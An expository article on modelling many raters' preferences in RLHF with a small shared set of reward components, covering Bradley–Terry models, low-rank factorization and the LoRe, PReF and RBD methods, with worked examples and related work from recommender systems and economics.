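# Modelling many raters' reward functions with a small set of shared components

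## What is a shared set of reward components?

A shared set of reward components is a small set of scoring functions that a statistical model combines to represent the preferences of many people. The functions are the same for everyone, and people differ only in how much weight each function gets. Three research groups proposed such models in March and April 2025 for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people judge the answers of a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, and developers then train the language model to give answers that people would judge more favourably.

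### Learning a reward function from comparisons

Most judgements in RLHF are comparisons, in which a rater sees a prompt and two responses and picks the better response. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in their statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, note that people often find this much easier than writing an ideal answer, and that qualities such as tone or politeness rarely have a single correct form. They give an example from PRISM, a dataset of feedback from 1,500 people in 75 countries. The prompt is a question about who is president of South Africa. One response is just the name Jacob Zuma, while the other gives the name Cyril Ramaphosa and includes advice to check a recent source. The rater chose the second.

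From many such choices a developer fits a reward function r(x, y), which gives response y to prompt x a score, higher when the rater likes it more. Nobody observes the score itself. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians also use to rate sports teams from match results. It sets the probability that a rater prefers response A to response B at

P(A over B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

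Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of 1 gives 0.73 and a lead of 3 gives 0.95. Fitting means finding the function that makes the recorded choices most probable. The formula uses only differences between scores, so adding the same constant to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, and the constant can't be determined from any number of comparisons.

A reward function also has to score text that no rater has seen, so it takes as input an embedding, the vector of numbers by which a language model represents a prompt and response. Liu and colleagues give its length as 768 numbers for the smallest GPT-2 model, 4,096 for LLaMA 7B and 12,288 for GPT-3. The simplest reward function is a weighted sum of these numbers, and fitting it is a logistic regression on the difference between two embeddings.

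### One reward for everyone, or one for each rater

Standard RLHF pools all raters' comparisons and fits one reward function to them. This works well if raters mostly agree. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of what happens when they don't, in which 51% of people prefer one response to a subjective question and 49% prefer the other. Always giving the majority's response leaves 49% of people unhappy every time, while picking between the responses in proportion to their popularity leaves everyone unhappy about half the time.

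*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) shows that a single reward function fitted to all raters' comparisons ranks responses by their Borda count, given unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs. A response's Borda count is the average probability, across all raters, that it beats the alternatives. A slight preference among many people can therefore outweigh a large benefit to a few. The paper gives the example of a college-admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from high-income families. Most of these users would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so training makes the chatbot mention it less. This benefits the majority slightly but deprives poorer students of information they depend on. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that anonymous comparisons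 cannot recover the average of the raters' own reward functions, so the pooled function is not that average.

At the other extreme, a developer could fit a separate reward function for each rater. This keeps all the disagreement, but it needs far more data than most people will provide. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) puts the usual requirement at thousands of comparisons per person. Real datasets contain far fewer. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) drew 200 raters from Community Alignment, a preference dataset covering five countries. Even though it kept only people with at least 50 usable comparisons, the median was 225 per rater. Separate models also have to learn what nearly everyone likes from scratch for each person, and they can't predict the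 preferences of someone who has not yet answered a question.

### The weighted sum

The middle course gives rater i the reward

rᵢ(x, y) = wᵢ · φ(x, y) = wᵢ₁φ₁(x, y) + wᵢ₂φ₂(x, y) + …, with K terms in all.

All raters share the same K components φ, but each rater i has their own K weights wᵢ. Barreto and colleagues call the components reward features, Shenfeld and colleagues call them base reward functions, and Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025) call them a reward basis in *LoRe*. The formula is the same in all three. Only the final weighting has to be linear, so each component can be an arbitrarily complicated function of the text. In the simplest version, each component is a weighted sum of the numbers in the embedding.

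Descriptions of these models often use familiar names for the components, such as conciseness and formality in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026). Fitted components have no labels, but names make an example easier to follow. This example has two components, detail and warmth, and three responses to the same prompt. Response A scores 2 on detail and 0.5 on warmth, B scores 1 and 1, and C scores 0 and 3. A differs from B by (1, −0.5). Among the raters, Ruth cares only about detail, Sam cares only about warmth, and Tom dislikes detail and mildly likes warmth.

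| Rater | Weights (detail, warmth) | Reward of A | Reward of B | Reward of C | A minus B | Probability of choosing A over B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | (1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.73 |
| Sam | (0, 1) | 0.5 | 1 | 3 | −0.5 | 0.38 |
| Tom | (−1, 0.5) | −1.75 | −0.5 | 1.5 | −1.25 | 0.22 |

Tom's difference, for instance, is −1 × 1 + 0.5 × (−0.5) = −1.25. Averaged over the three raters, the probability of choosing A is 0.44. A system that must treat everyone alike does best by always giving B, which matches the rater's choice 56% of the time. A system that can identify the rater can give A to Ruth and B to Sam and Tom, which matches their choices 71% of the time. Barreto and colleagues show that identifying the rater can never lower the best achievable match rate, though there is no gain if every rater favours the same response.

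Tom's weight on detail is negative. Barreto et al., Shenfeld et al. and Eldagla et al. all allow negative weights. Bose et al. use simplex weights, which are non-negative and sum to one, so their model can't describe Tom by mixing a component that rewards detail with one that rewards warmth. It would need another component that scores detail negatively.

### The matrix and its rank

The three reward columns of the table form a matrix with one row per rater and one column per response. Bose and colleagues start from this matrix, an idea they take from collaborative ranking, which infers one person's preferences with the help of other people's. With N raters, M responses and K components, the N × M matrix of rewards factors into an N × K matrix of weights times a K × M matrix of component scores.

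The smallest K for which this works exactly is the matrix's rank. In the table, Tom's row equals half of Sam's row minus Ruth's, so the three raters need only two components and the rank is two. If everyone's tastes were unrelated, the rank could be as high as the number of raters, and sharing would not reduce the number of components needed. Low rank is therefore an empirical claim about people that may be false.

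At rank one, every rater has the same reward function up to a multiplier. Liu and colleagues describe a common model of this form, in which the multiplier represents a rater's reliability. A larger multiplier means that the rater's choices follow the shared ranking more closely. But it could also mean that the rater has stronger preferences, and this ambiguity remains at higher rank. Doubling all of Ruth's weights raises her probability of choosing A from 0.73 to 0.88, and we can't tell from the comparisons whether she feels more strongly or answers more carefully.

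Shenfeld and colleagues set up the matrix slightly differently, with a column for each pair of responses and, in each cell, the probability that the rater chooses one over the other. The factorization then applies to the reward differences, which σ turns into probabilities. A developer sees only yes-or-no answers, and most cells are empty.

For language models, the matrix is too wide to write down. Bose and colleagues point out that vocabularies run from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and that texts can be thousands of tokens long, so the number of possible items is astronomical. They replace the matrix of component scores with a function, the φ of the formula, that computes any column from the embedding when needed. This lets the model score responses that did not exist when the raters gave their answers.

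Different sets of components can give the same rewards. If we replace detail and warmth with two new components, detail plus warmth and detail minus warmth, Ruth's weights become (0.5, 0.5), Sam's (0.5, −0.5) and Tom's (−0.25, −0.75), and every reward in the table stays the same. Shenfeld and colleagues note that any invertible mixing of the components preserves the rewards if the weights are adjusted to match. So when weights can be negative, a good fit supports the rewards it predicts for each rater, but it is not evidence that people have "detail" or any other single component in mind when they choose.

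### Types of rater

A simpler way to share data is to sort raters into a few types and fit one reward function per type. This is the special case of the formula in which each rater has one weight of 1 and the rest are 0. It can describe Ruth and Sam with two types, but Tom would need a third, even though the table has rank two. A model with K types has exactly K reward functions, whereas continuous weights on K components allow infinitely many.

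Bose and colleagues object to types that researchers fix in advance from demographics or personality, because people within a group also differ. But types can also be inferred from people's choices, and *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) surveys methods that do this while optimizing a separate policy for each type. Types may also suit a population that falls into a few camps, since placing a new person then means choosing among K options instead of estimating K numbers. A 70% chance that someone is a Ruth describes uncertainty about her type, not a mixed taste like that of a person who gives detail a weight of 0.7.

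### Disagreement and noise

Two raters who choose differently may still have the same taste. Under the Bradley–Terry model, Ruth picks B over A 27% of the time even though she prefers A. Personal weights can only help with lasting differences between raters, so their benefit depends on how much of the observed disagreement is lasting.

Anonymous comparisons can't show why raters disagree. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that an even split on a pair could equally come from two camps with fixed and opposite views, from a population in which everyone answers at random, or from people who see no difference but have to choose. Letting raters abstain reveals who sees no difference, and asking the same rater twice helps identify lasting disagreement between raters. Two different raters conflict more often than one rater conflicts with herself, and the gap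 is exactly half the variance, across raters, of their average answer, counting one response as +1 and the other as −1.

In a population with equal numbers of Ruths, Sams and Toms, two people drawn at random disagree about A and B 49% of the time. A person drawn at random who answers twice, with no memory of the first answer, gives two different answers 40% of the time. Lasting differences between people account for only nine percentage points of the disagreement, even though Ruth and Tom want nearly opposite things.

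Raters don't always agree with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days and chose the same side in 68.0% of them, or 58.6% where their first preference had been slight. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) also reports high inconsistency among qualified evaluators judging complex, high-quality responses. If a rater's two answers are independent given her taste, a rater who picks her favoured side with probability 0.8 agrees with herself 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). Under that assumption, even a perfect model of each participant could have predicted at most about 80% of the choices in the first study. Ten people are too few to determine this limit, and it will vary with the material, but a model's accuracy is hard to interpret without a rough estimate of it.

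Shared components can reveal lasting differences between raters without repeated questions. If Tom really dislikes detail, his answers on some pairs should help predict his answers on others. The data must record which comparisons came from the same person, and Barreto and colleagues note that a non-identifying number is enough. The test is held-out accuracy, which is how often the model predicts the preferred response in comparisons left out of the fitting. Weights that only follow the noise in a rater's answers will improve the fit but won't raise held-out accuracy, and may lower it.

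### What the model has to achieve

Whether a shared set of components is worth using depends partly on how much of the raters' lasting disagreement a small number of components can capture. Too few will miss some people's tastes, but with too many, as Barreto and colleagues warn, the model can turn back into a separate reward function for each rater. It also depends on how much data the sharing saves, since a new rater requires only K weights once the components are in place.

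A model can predict well for seen raters, whose comparisons helped to fit the components, but still fail for unseen raters. Barreto and colleagues separate predictions for the two groups. Bose and colleagues reported better predictions for unseen raters than earlier methods gave, but Eldagla and colleagues dispute this. They found a fault in the released code that let the model distinguish preferred responses from rejected ones by their formatting. In their own model, fitted to corrected data from PRISM and Community Alignment, adding personal weights did not reliably improve predictions over using only the part of the reward that all raters share.

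## What did earlier work on ranking and choice establish?

Researchers in recommender systems, economics and psychology each arrived at a version of the weighted sum before RLHF, and some proved how many comparisons it takes to fit one. Much of this work dealt with a fixed list of options, such as films or brands, that many people had judged.

### From ratings to comparisons

A film recommender starts from a table with a row for each user and a column for each film, in which most cells are empty. Bose and colleagues cite 2009 work by Koren and colleagues on matrix factorization for the idea of filling in the table collaboratively. Matrix factorization gives each user and each film a vector of K numbers, just as the previous section factored the reward matrix. Fitting means choosing the vectors that best reproduce the known ratings, usually with a penalty on large values. The procedure alone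 does not guarantee that any given number of ratings is enough.

Collaborative ranking uses comparisons rather than ratings. People use rating scales differently, so one person's four stars may be another's three, but a choice between two films doesn't depend on a scale. In *Individualized Rank Aggregation using Nuclear Norm Regularization*, Lu and Negahban (2014) proved that under the Bradley–Terry model, the total number of comparisons needed is of the same order as the number of ratings needed. This holds even though someone who rates p films has implicitly compared all p(p − 1)/2 pairs of them.

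Lu and Negahban's method estimates the whole table of scores at once. Ideally, it would find the best-fitting table of rank K, but Park, Zhang and colleagues (2015) point out in *Preference Completion* that this problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves it efficiently in general. Lu and Negahban instead add a penalty on the nuclear norm, the sum of the table's singular values. These values measure the size of the independent patterns in the table, and the number of nonzero values is the rank. For the rewards of Ruth, Sam and Tom in the previous section, the singular values are 3.44, 3 and 0, so the rank is 2. Penalizing their sum pushes the small ones to zero, and the new problem is convex, so standard methods can solve it.

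With N raters, M items and n comparisons in total, the squared error of the estimated table is at most of order

K d log d / n, where d = (N + M)/2,

if the true table has rank K and its squared entries sum to at most one. Doubling the comparisons therefore halves the bound. Lu and Negahban checked this on simulated tables of rank 4 with between 100 and 250 users and as many items, and the errors for all sizes fell on roughly the same curve once they divided n by K d log d.

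The guarantee also requires that no single score be too large. Lu and Negahban give the example of a table of zeros with one +1 and one −1 in the same row. The table has rank one, but randomly chosen comparisons would almost never involve those two cells. Low rank alone is therefore not enough to recover a strong preference that one person has about very few items.

### The number of comparisons per person

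Park and colleagues studied how well the fitted table predicts choices, which is a less demanding goal than recovering the scores. About K(N + M) comparisons in total are enough, multiplied by the square of log(N + M). We can see where this comes from by counting unknowns, since there are K weights for each rater and K component scores for each item. Dividing by the number of raters gives

K + K(M/N) comparisons per rater, apart from the logarithms.

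The first K is the data needed to learn the rater's own weights. The second term is the rater's share of the data needed to learn the components, and it shrinks as more raters join. Park and colleagues also proved that no method can improve on this by more than the logarithmic factors. They put the requirement for a rater modelled alone at about K M log M.

With 1,000 raters, 1,000 items and K = 5, the formula gives 10 comparisons per rater without the logarithms and about 580 with them, while modelling each rater alone takes about 35,000. The theorems leave a constant multiplier unspecified, so these numbers illustrate how the requirement grows but can't be used to decide how much data to collect. Here the logarithms multiply the requirement by about 58, a factor that the phrase "a few comparisons per person" can leave out.

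The convex method has to handle all N × M scores, which is slow for large tables. Park and colleagues wrote an algorithm for large tables that stores only the two sets of vectors. It ranked items better than common baselines on several recommendation datasets, but it may not find the best solution, so the theorem doesn't cover it directly.

*Nonparametric Preference Completion* (2017) describes a nearest-neighbour method that uses other people's data without the low-rank assumption that a few components generate everyone's tastes. It predicts a user's choice between two items by a vote among users with similar rankings, or picks at random if there are no such users. The method needs neighbours who have judged the items in question.

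### Errors for one person

Both guarantees for low-rank tables limit the total or average error over the whole table, so a model could satisfy them and still be badly wrong about a few raters. *Uncertainty Quantification for Ranking with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Fan, Kwon and Zhu, 2025) instead bounds the largest error in any single cell. It also constructs tests of whether a group, or one named person, prefers one item to another.

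Fan and colleagues let a person's score for an item be any sufficiently smooth function of a few hidden features of the item. A weighted sum of R standard functions, such as polynomials, approximates the choice probabilities. The table of probabilities, with a row per person and a column per pair of items, therefore has a rank of about R, even though scores can be nonlinear in the features. They fit this table by least squares with a nuclear-norm penalty, then convert the probabilities into score differences and average these to get scores. The penalty biases the estimates, so they need a further correction before any test.

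When the number of raters grows with the square of the number of items, the comparisons needed per person depend on R, on how evenly the data determine the components, and only logarithmically on the number of people and items. Fitting one person alone would take a number of comparisons at least proportional to the number of items. This is a strong result, but a catalogue of 1,000 items would need about a million raters for it to apply. The tests for individuals also assume that the researcher knows the rank of the table of score differences, although methods exist to estimate it.

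### Distributions of taste in economics

Economists often want to predict what a population will do, for example how many commuters would use a new train line. For this they need to know how weights vary across people, and not necessarily what each person's weights are. In a random-coefficient logit model, also called mixed logit, each option has known attributes z, such as its price and journey time. Each person has their own weights on these attributes, and the weights follow a distribution f across the population, often a normal distribution. Given someone's weights w, their choice between two options follows the Bradley–Terry formula. For a stranger, the probability is the average of that formula over the population:

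P(A over B) = ∫ σ(w · (z_A − z_B)) f(w) dw.

Averaging the predictions for different people gives a different result from predicting the choice of someone with their average weights. In the earlier example, Ruth would choose response A over response C 88% of the time, Sam 8% and Tom 4%, which averages to 33%. A person with the average of their weights would choose A only 22% of the time. The distribution of weights in the population is a sensible first guess for someone who has answered few questions. Once that person has made some choices, Bayes' theorem shifts the distribution towards weights that would make those choices likely.

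Mixed logit requires a list of attributes, but factor-analytic choice models infer a few hidden attributes from the choices themselves, along with the distribution of people's weights on them. Elrod and Keane developed such a model in 1995, though they used probit, which replaces the logistic curve with the normal distribution's. Describing how tastes for 20 brands vary together would normally take 20 variances and 190 covariances. If two factors generate the differences in taste, 40 numbers are enough, two for each brand. This is the same low-rank assumption that collaborative ranking makes, applied to how tastes vary across a population instead of to a table of named people.

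### Ideal points

The psychologist Clyde Coombs's work on preference, notably *A Theory of Data* (1964), gives each person an ideal point and assumes that they prefer whatever lies nearest to it. This allows for people who may like a certain amount of warmth best, whereas a weighted sum of detail and warmth implies that, if some warmth is good, more is better. Suppose someone's ideal warmth is 1 and a response's score is minus its squared distance from that ideal. The earlier responses A, B and C, with warmth 0.5, 1 and 3, then score −0.25, 0 and −4. B comes first, which would be impossible with a weight on warmth alone.

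Canal, Mason and colleagues (2022), in *One for All*, give each person an ideal point uᵢ but assume that everyone judges distance in the same way. They describe each item by d known numbers z, and a matrix G determines how much each number, and each pair of numbers, contributes to distance. Multiplying out the squared distance gives

rᵢ(z) = −(z − uᵢ)ᵀG(z − uᵢ) = −zᵀGz + 2uᵢᵀGz − uᵢᵀGuᵢ.

The last term is the same for every item, so it cancels when a person compares two items. The first term is the same for every person, and the middle term is a sum of the item's features, weighted by the person's own weights 2Guᵢ. An ideal-point model therefore also has shared components, one of which is a curved function with the same weight for everyone. PAL, a later method for language models, also builds on ideal points.

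The number of comparisons Canal and colleagues require has the same form as the number for a low-rank table. Everyone shares the matrix G, which contains d(d + 1)/2 separate numbers, and each person's ideal point adds d more. If d = 10 and each answer gave the exact difference between two squared distances, one person alone would have to give 65 answers, while a group of 100 would need an average of only 10.55 each. With ordinary yes-or-no choices, the number needed per person grows as d + d²/N for N people, again ignoring logarithms. If G has a low rank q, the number per person falls to the order of q, although the proof requires at least on the order of d² people. Canal and colleagues suspect that on the order of d people would be enough.

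They also tested the model on an existing dataset in which 48 respondents had compared every pair of 37 colours. Three numbers described each colour's lightness, red versus green, and blue versus yellow. Learning a shared G gave much better predictions than using ordinary distance in this colour space. It also did slightly better than learning a separate G for each respondent when each had answered fewer than 20 questions, but with many more answers the separate models appeared to do better. A separate model needs little data when there are only three features, so this is an easy case for fitting people individually. Still, it shows that sharing can reduce accuracy once there is enough data to learn how people differ.

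### Rewards inferred from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning estimates a reward function from what someone does, such as the routes a commuter takes, without asking for comparisons. A common approach is to write the reward as a weighted sum of known features, so that commuters with different weights on speed, cost and crowding choose different routes. *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Tran, Wan and colleagues, 2026) describes methods, beginning with Babeş-Vroman and colleagues (2011), that infer a fixed number of reward functions and assign each demonstrator to a mixture of them. Many of these methods form the groups directly from known features.

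Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf (2011), in *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning*, give each demonstrator a separate reward function over the situations in the environment, without using features or components. They assume that all these functions come from one population distribution, which they also estimate. This is closer to mixed logit than to a low-rank table, since the demonstrators share a distribution over rewards rather than a small set of building blocks. In simulations with randomly generated tasks, this method produced better behaviour than their earlier one, which assumed a single reward function for all demonstrations. The advantage grew with the number of demonstrations, while the earlier method slowly got worse.

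Later methods did learn shared building blocks. Mendez, Shivkumar and Eaton (2018), in *Lifelong Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied a system that learns tasks one after another. According to a NeurIPS reviewer, their method continually updates a shared set of reward components and combines them with coefficients for each task. Abdulhai, Jaques and Levine (2022), in *Basis for Intentions*, learned a basis from earlier reinforcement learning and then inferred new reward functions from fewer than 100 recorded trajectories.

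Tran and colleagues apply the low-rank assumption to behaviour instead of reward, specifically to the log-odds of each action compared with a reference action. A low-rank reward does not guarantee low-rank behaviour, because planning ahead combines rewards in a nonlinear way. Raters who compare two responses do not plan ahead, so in the Bradley–Terry model a low-rank reward does give low-rank log-odds.

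Another of their results applies more directly here. People need not all have visited every situation, but those who visited a given situation must between them vary along all the hidden dimensions. In the earlier example, if only people like Ruth had judged a response, their choices would show how detailed it was but not how warm, so a model could not predict what Sam would think of it.

### When every response is new

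Matrix factorization learns a film's K numbers from people who have judged that film, but a language model almost always writes a new response that nobody has judged. More data doesn't solve the problem, because each comparison of two new responses adds 2K unknown numbers and only one yes-or-no answer. In the formula K + K(M/N), the number of items M keeps rising with the amount of data.

Mixed logit and Canal and colleagues' model avoid this because they score options by their known features, so they can score an option that nobody has seen. For a language model's responses, an embedding can supply the features, as in the model of Bose and colleagues. If each component is a weighted sum of an embedding's D numbers, the K components together have KD numbers to learn, however many responses the raters judge. With K = 5, 1,000 raters and an embedding of 4,096 numbers, that is about 20 shared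 numbers per rater, plus five personal weights. This only counts unknowns, and guarantees need further assumptions about the data.

The change also removes an advantage of the table. Matrix factorization can capture a film's appeal to certain people even when no catalogue records the reason, because the film has its own column and many people have judged it. But a function of the embedding must give the same score to two responses with the same embedding. If some raters consistently prefer one of them for a reason the embedding leaves out, such as whether a claim about their own town is true, the model can only treat their preference as noise.

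## How are the components and weights learned together?

If a developer knew either the components or how much Ruth, Sam and Tom cared about each one, they could work out the other from the three raters' choices. The developer knows neither, so they have to estimate both from the same comparisons. This section describes three methods for doing this: LoRe (Bose and colleagues), PReF (Shenfeld and colleagues) and Reward Basis Decomposition, or RBD (Eldagla and colleagues). All three use the weighted sum, but they differ in how they start training, which weights they allow and what they penalize.

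### Why the joint problem is harder

For a single comparison, let Δφ be the K component scores of the chosen response minus those of the rejected one. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a rater with weights w makes this choice with probability σ(w · Δφ). The loss is the negative logarithm of that probability,

loss = log(1 + exp(−w · Δφ)).

The loss on a comparison is 0.69 when the two responses have equal rewards, and it approaches zero as the chosen response's reward increases relative to the other's. Fitting means minimizing the total loss over all comparisons.

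The weights are easy to fit when the components are known. Δφ is then a list of K numbers, and w · Δφ is a linear function of the weights. The loss is a convex function of w · Δφ, meaning its graph never bends downwards, and a sum of convex functions is also convex. Any local minimum is therefore the best fit overall. As Shenfeld and colleagues note, this is plain logistic regression. We can also fit each rater's weights separately, because they affect only the losses on that rater's comparisons.

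When the components are unknown too, the loss depends on products of unknowns and is no longer convex. For example, suppose there is one component with weight w, and it multiplies a single-number embedding by a. If the embedding is higher by 1 for the chosen response, the loss is log(1 + exp(−wa)). This equals 0.31 at both w = a = 1 and w = a = −1, but 0.69 at their midpoint, w = a = 0. A convex function can't be higher at the midpoint than at both ends.

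Training that starts near the midpoint, where w and a are both zero, moves slowly because changing either one has no effect while the other is zero.

If each component is a weighted sum of the embedding's numbers, the loss is also convex in the components for fixed weights. A developer can therefore alternate between improving the weights and improving the components. Eldagla and colleagues report that LoRe's released code does this. An exact step of either kind never raises the loss, but the process can stop at a point where the loss is not the lowest possible.

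### LoRe: mixtures of components on a frozen embedding

Bose and colleagues start from a pretrained reward model that gives one score for everyone. They keep its embedding e(x, y), a vector of 4,096 numbers, and replace its final scoring step with

φ(x, y) = A e(x, y),

where A is a matrix with K rows and 4,096 columns. Each row defines one component. The pretrained model stays frozen, so training changes only A and the raters' weights. Bose and colleagues also describe versions that replace A with a small neural network or adjust the pretrained model's earlier layers, but their experiments all use the linear map.

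LoRe's weights are simplex weights. To keep them non-negative with a sum of one, the code gives each rater K unrestricted numbers and converts them with the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each number and divides the results by their total. Training then minimizes

Σᵢ (1/nᵢ) Σ log(1 + exp(−wᵢ · Δφ)),

where the inner sum covers the nᵢ comparisons of rater i and the outer sum covers all seen raters. Dividing by nᵢ averages the loss within each rater, so someone who made 200 comparisons counts as much as someone who made four. Bose and colleagues minimize this with Adam, a standard form of gradient descent, and choose K from values between 2 and 50 by checking accuracy on held-out data.

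The published objective has no penalty, so the model can easily overfit. In PRISM, Bose and colleagues had 643 seen raters with an average of 3.84 comparisons each, or about 2,470 in total. Even one component has 4,096 adjustable numbers. If the 2,470 embedding differences are linearly independent, a single component can match every recorded choice, whatever the raters like. A perfect fit to the training data is therefore not evidence of shared or personal tastes. When Eldagla and colleagues trained LoRe on Community Alignment, it matched 99.5% of the training comparisons but only 61% of the held-out ones. The released code includes an optional term that pulls the components towards the pretrained model's own scoring direction, but Eldagla and colleagues switched it off to match the published objective.

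### PReF: starting from the table of answers

PReF needs several raters to judge the same pairs of responses. Their answers form a table of raters by pairs, containing a 1 if the rater chose the first response and a 0 if they chose the second. Training has four steps:

1. Compute the singular value decomposition (SVD) of the table, which writes it as a sum of patterns. Each pattern has one number per rater, one number per pair, and a singular value. Keep the K patterns with the largest singular values.
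2. Multiply the rater numbers and the pair numbers by the square root of the singular value. This gives K starting weights for each rater and K starting score differences for each pair.
3. Train a neural network to reproduce these score differences from the text, by least squares.
4. Adjust the network and the weights together to minimize the Bradley–Terry loss plus a penalty on the squared weights.

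In most of the experiments, the network was a small language model (Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion parameters) with a linear layer on top that outputs the K scores. Shenfeld and colleagues used eight components for a dataset in which 84 simulated raters all judged the same 100 pairs.

For a complete table, the SVD in the first step gives the closest table of rank K in squared error, and standard software finds it without a random start. This is only a rough guess at the rewards, because a 0 in the original table records a choice of the second response, while a reward difference of 0 means that either choice is equally likely. A rater who always chose the second response would therefore start with weights of zero, as if they had no preference. The last step has to correct such errors.

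A random start is riskier because the components and weights shape each other from the beginning. Each comparison pushes a component in the direction of the embedding difference, in proportion to the rater's current weight on that component. Suppose Ruth and Tom make opposite choices. Their pushes largely cancel if their random weights have the same sign, but reinforce each other if the signs are opposite. The random draw therefore affects what each component begins to measure, and the weights then adapt to that. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the problem's many local minima to this coupling. At some of these minima, the weights carry no information about the raters.

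When ten models were trained on the same data from different random seeds, the results varied much more without the SVD start, especially for new raters. Removing the penalty also increased the variation. This shows that both the SVD start and the penalty help, but not that local minima are the reason.

Theory doesn't settle whether learning the components and weights together requires a specially chosen starting point. *Nonconvex Optimization Meets Low-Rank Matrix Factorization* (Chi, Lu and Chen, 2018) describes two approaches with performance guarantees. One begins from a tailored start and refines it, while the other studies the loss landscape to show that a special start is unnecessary. *Global Optimality in Low-rank Matrix Optimization* (2017) explains that factoring a matrix can create false minima even when the loss is convex in the matrix as a whole. But *Matrix Completion has No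 Spurious Local Minimum* (2016) proves that there are none when filling in a low-rank table from some of its entries, which helps explain why random starts often work there. That proof assumes that the known entries are the true values, so it doesn't cover yes-or-no answers. It also doesn't cover components computed by a neural network.

Requiring raters to share pairs is a serious restriction. Suppose that each pair has only one rater and we fill the empty cells with zeros. Then no two rows of the table have a 1 in the same column, and each pattern in the SVD describes a single rater. The K largest patterns would belong to the K people who chose the first response most often, regardless of their tastes. Raters don't share pairs in the original PRISM data, so Shenfeld and colleagues used language models to simulate its participants. With 50 simulated raters per pair, they obtained about 110,000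 answers, which filled only about 3% of the table. LoRe and RBD don't need raters to share pairs, because the embedding connects different responses.

### RBD: a population part and a personal part

LoRe and PReF give each rater one set of weights, which mixes what everyone likes with what is particular to that person. RBD separates the two by writing rater i's weights as

wᵢ = w̄ + δᵢ,

where w̄ is the same for everyone and δᵢ is the rater's personal deviation. Setting all the deviations to zero leaves the population reward, a single reward function that researchers can test on its own.

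Like LoRe, RBD uses components that are linear in a frozen embedding of 4,096 numbers. A set of weights therefore amounts to a direction in the embedding space, a list of 4,096 numbers that multiply the embedding to give the reward. Let p be the direction for the population part and dᵢ the direction for rater i's deviation. RBD minimizes

average loss over all comparisons + λ_pop ‖p‖² + λ_dev × average of ‖dᵢ‖² over raters.

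The two penalties discourage large rewards of either kind, and a developer can adjust each penalty separately. Penalizing squared deviations is similar to assuming, as in mixed logit, that people's tastes are normally distributed around a common centre.

Without the penalties, the split would be arbitrary, because adding something to w̄ and subtracting it from every δᵢ changes no prediction. A short calculation shows what the penalties choose. For fixed total directions p + dᵢ, the penalty is smallest when

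p = λ_dev / (λ_pop + λ_dev) × the average of the raters' total directions.

Eldagla and colleagues chose λ_pop = 0.01 and λ_dev = 10 by testing on validation data. This makes the factor 0.999, so the population reward is almost exactly the average of the raters' fitted rewards. For Ruth, Sam and Tom, the average weights are 0 on detail and 0.5 on warmth. Their deviations from that average, with detail listed first, are (1, −0.5), (0, 0.5) and (−1, 0). Ruth's and Tom's opposite views on detail cancel in the population part and appear only in their deviations.

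The penalty on deviations was a thousand times larger than the one on the population reward, which could hide real differences between people. However, removing the deviation penalty did not make the deviations useful on Community Alignment.

RBD trains all its parts together from random values instead of starting from an SVD. With 4,096 numbers in each sum, the first reward differences can be so large that σ is almost flat and training stalls, so Eldagla and colleagues scale the components to give the initial differences a standard deviation of one. While tuning, they found that changing only the random start moved validation accuracy by about three percentage points. Neighbouring penalty settings differed by only about 0.1 points, so they had to give every setting the same start to compare them fairly.

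With longer training, RBD's results depended much less on its random starting point. Ten runs on 941 raters from Community Alignment, each from a different random start, were compared by the cosine similarity of their population directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The average was 0.82 after 1,500 training steps, which made it look as if there were several solutions, but 0.9999 after 10,000 steps. Held-out accuracy rose only from 68.0% to 68.1%. Some of the instability in PReF may also come from stopping early, because Shenfeld and colleagues trained it for only 500 to 1,000 steps. However, PReF trains a neural network and uses a different penalty, so longer training may not help it in the same way.

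### Why single components have no fixed meaning

The first section showed that the components "detail" and "warmth" can be replaced with their sum and difference. The general proof takes one line. Let R be any invertible K × K matrix. Replace the components φ with Rφ, and replace each rater's weights wᵢᵀ, written as a row, with wᵢᵀR⁻¹. The rater's reward is then

(wᵢᵀR⁻¹)(Rφ) = wᵢᵀ(R⁻¹R)φ = wᵢᵀφ,

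the same as before. Since no reward changes, no predicted probability changes either, and the comparisons can't favour one version over the other. The matrix R has K² numbers, so a model with eight components has 64 numbers that no amount of data can determine.

This is also the only ambiguity in the factorization, provided that no component is a combination of the others and that the raters' weights vary in all K dimensions. Suppose the components φ with weight matrix W give the same rewards as φ′ with W′, so that Wφ = W′φ′. Under these conditions, W has a left inverse, and multiplying both sides by it shows that each component in φ is a fixed mixture of those in φ′. Two perfect fits can therefore differ in every component while giving each rater the same total reward.

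A suitable R can turn any nonzero mixture of the components into the first component, or reverse a component's sign. Eldagla and colleagues therefore analyse only the population direction and each rater's total direction, which R leaves unchanged. When they need separate axes, they compute the main directions in which the raters' deviations vary, then rotate them by a standard rule.

The ambiguity affects penalties too. PReF penalizes the weights but not the components. Dividing all the weights by ten and multiplying the components by ten leaves every prediction unchanged but cuts the penalty to a hundredth. Further rescaling can make the penalty as small as we like, unless something else limits the size of the components. The penalty's stabilizing effect must therefore come from how training proceeds, or from limits on how far the network's outputs can grow. RBD's penalties apply to the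 reward directions, so this rescaling doesn't affect them.

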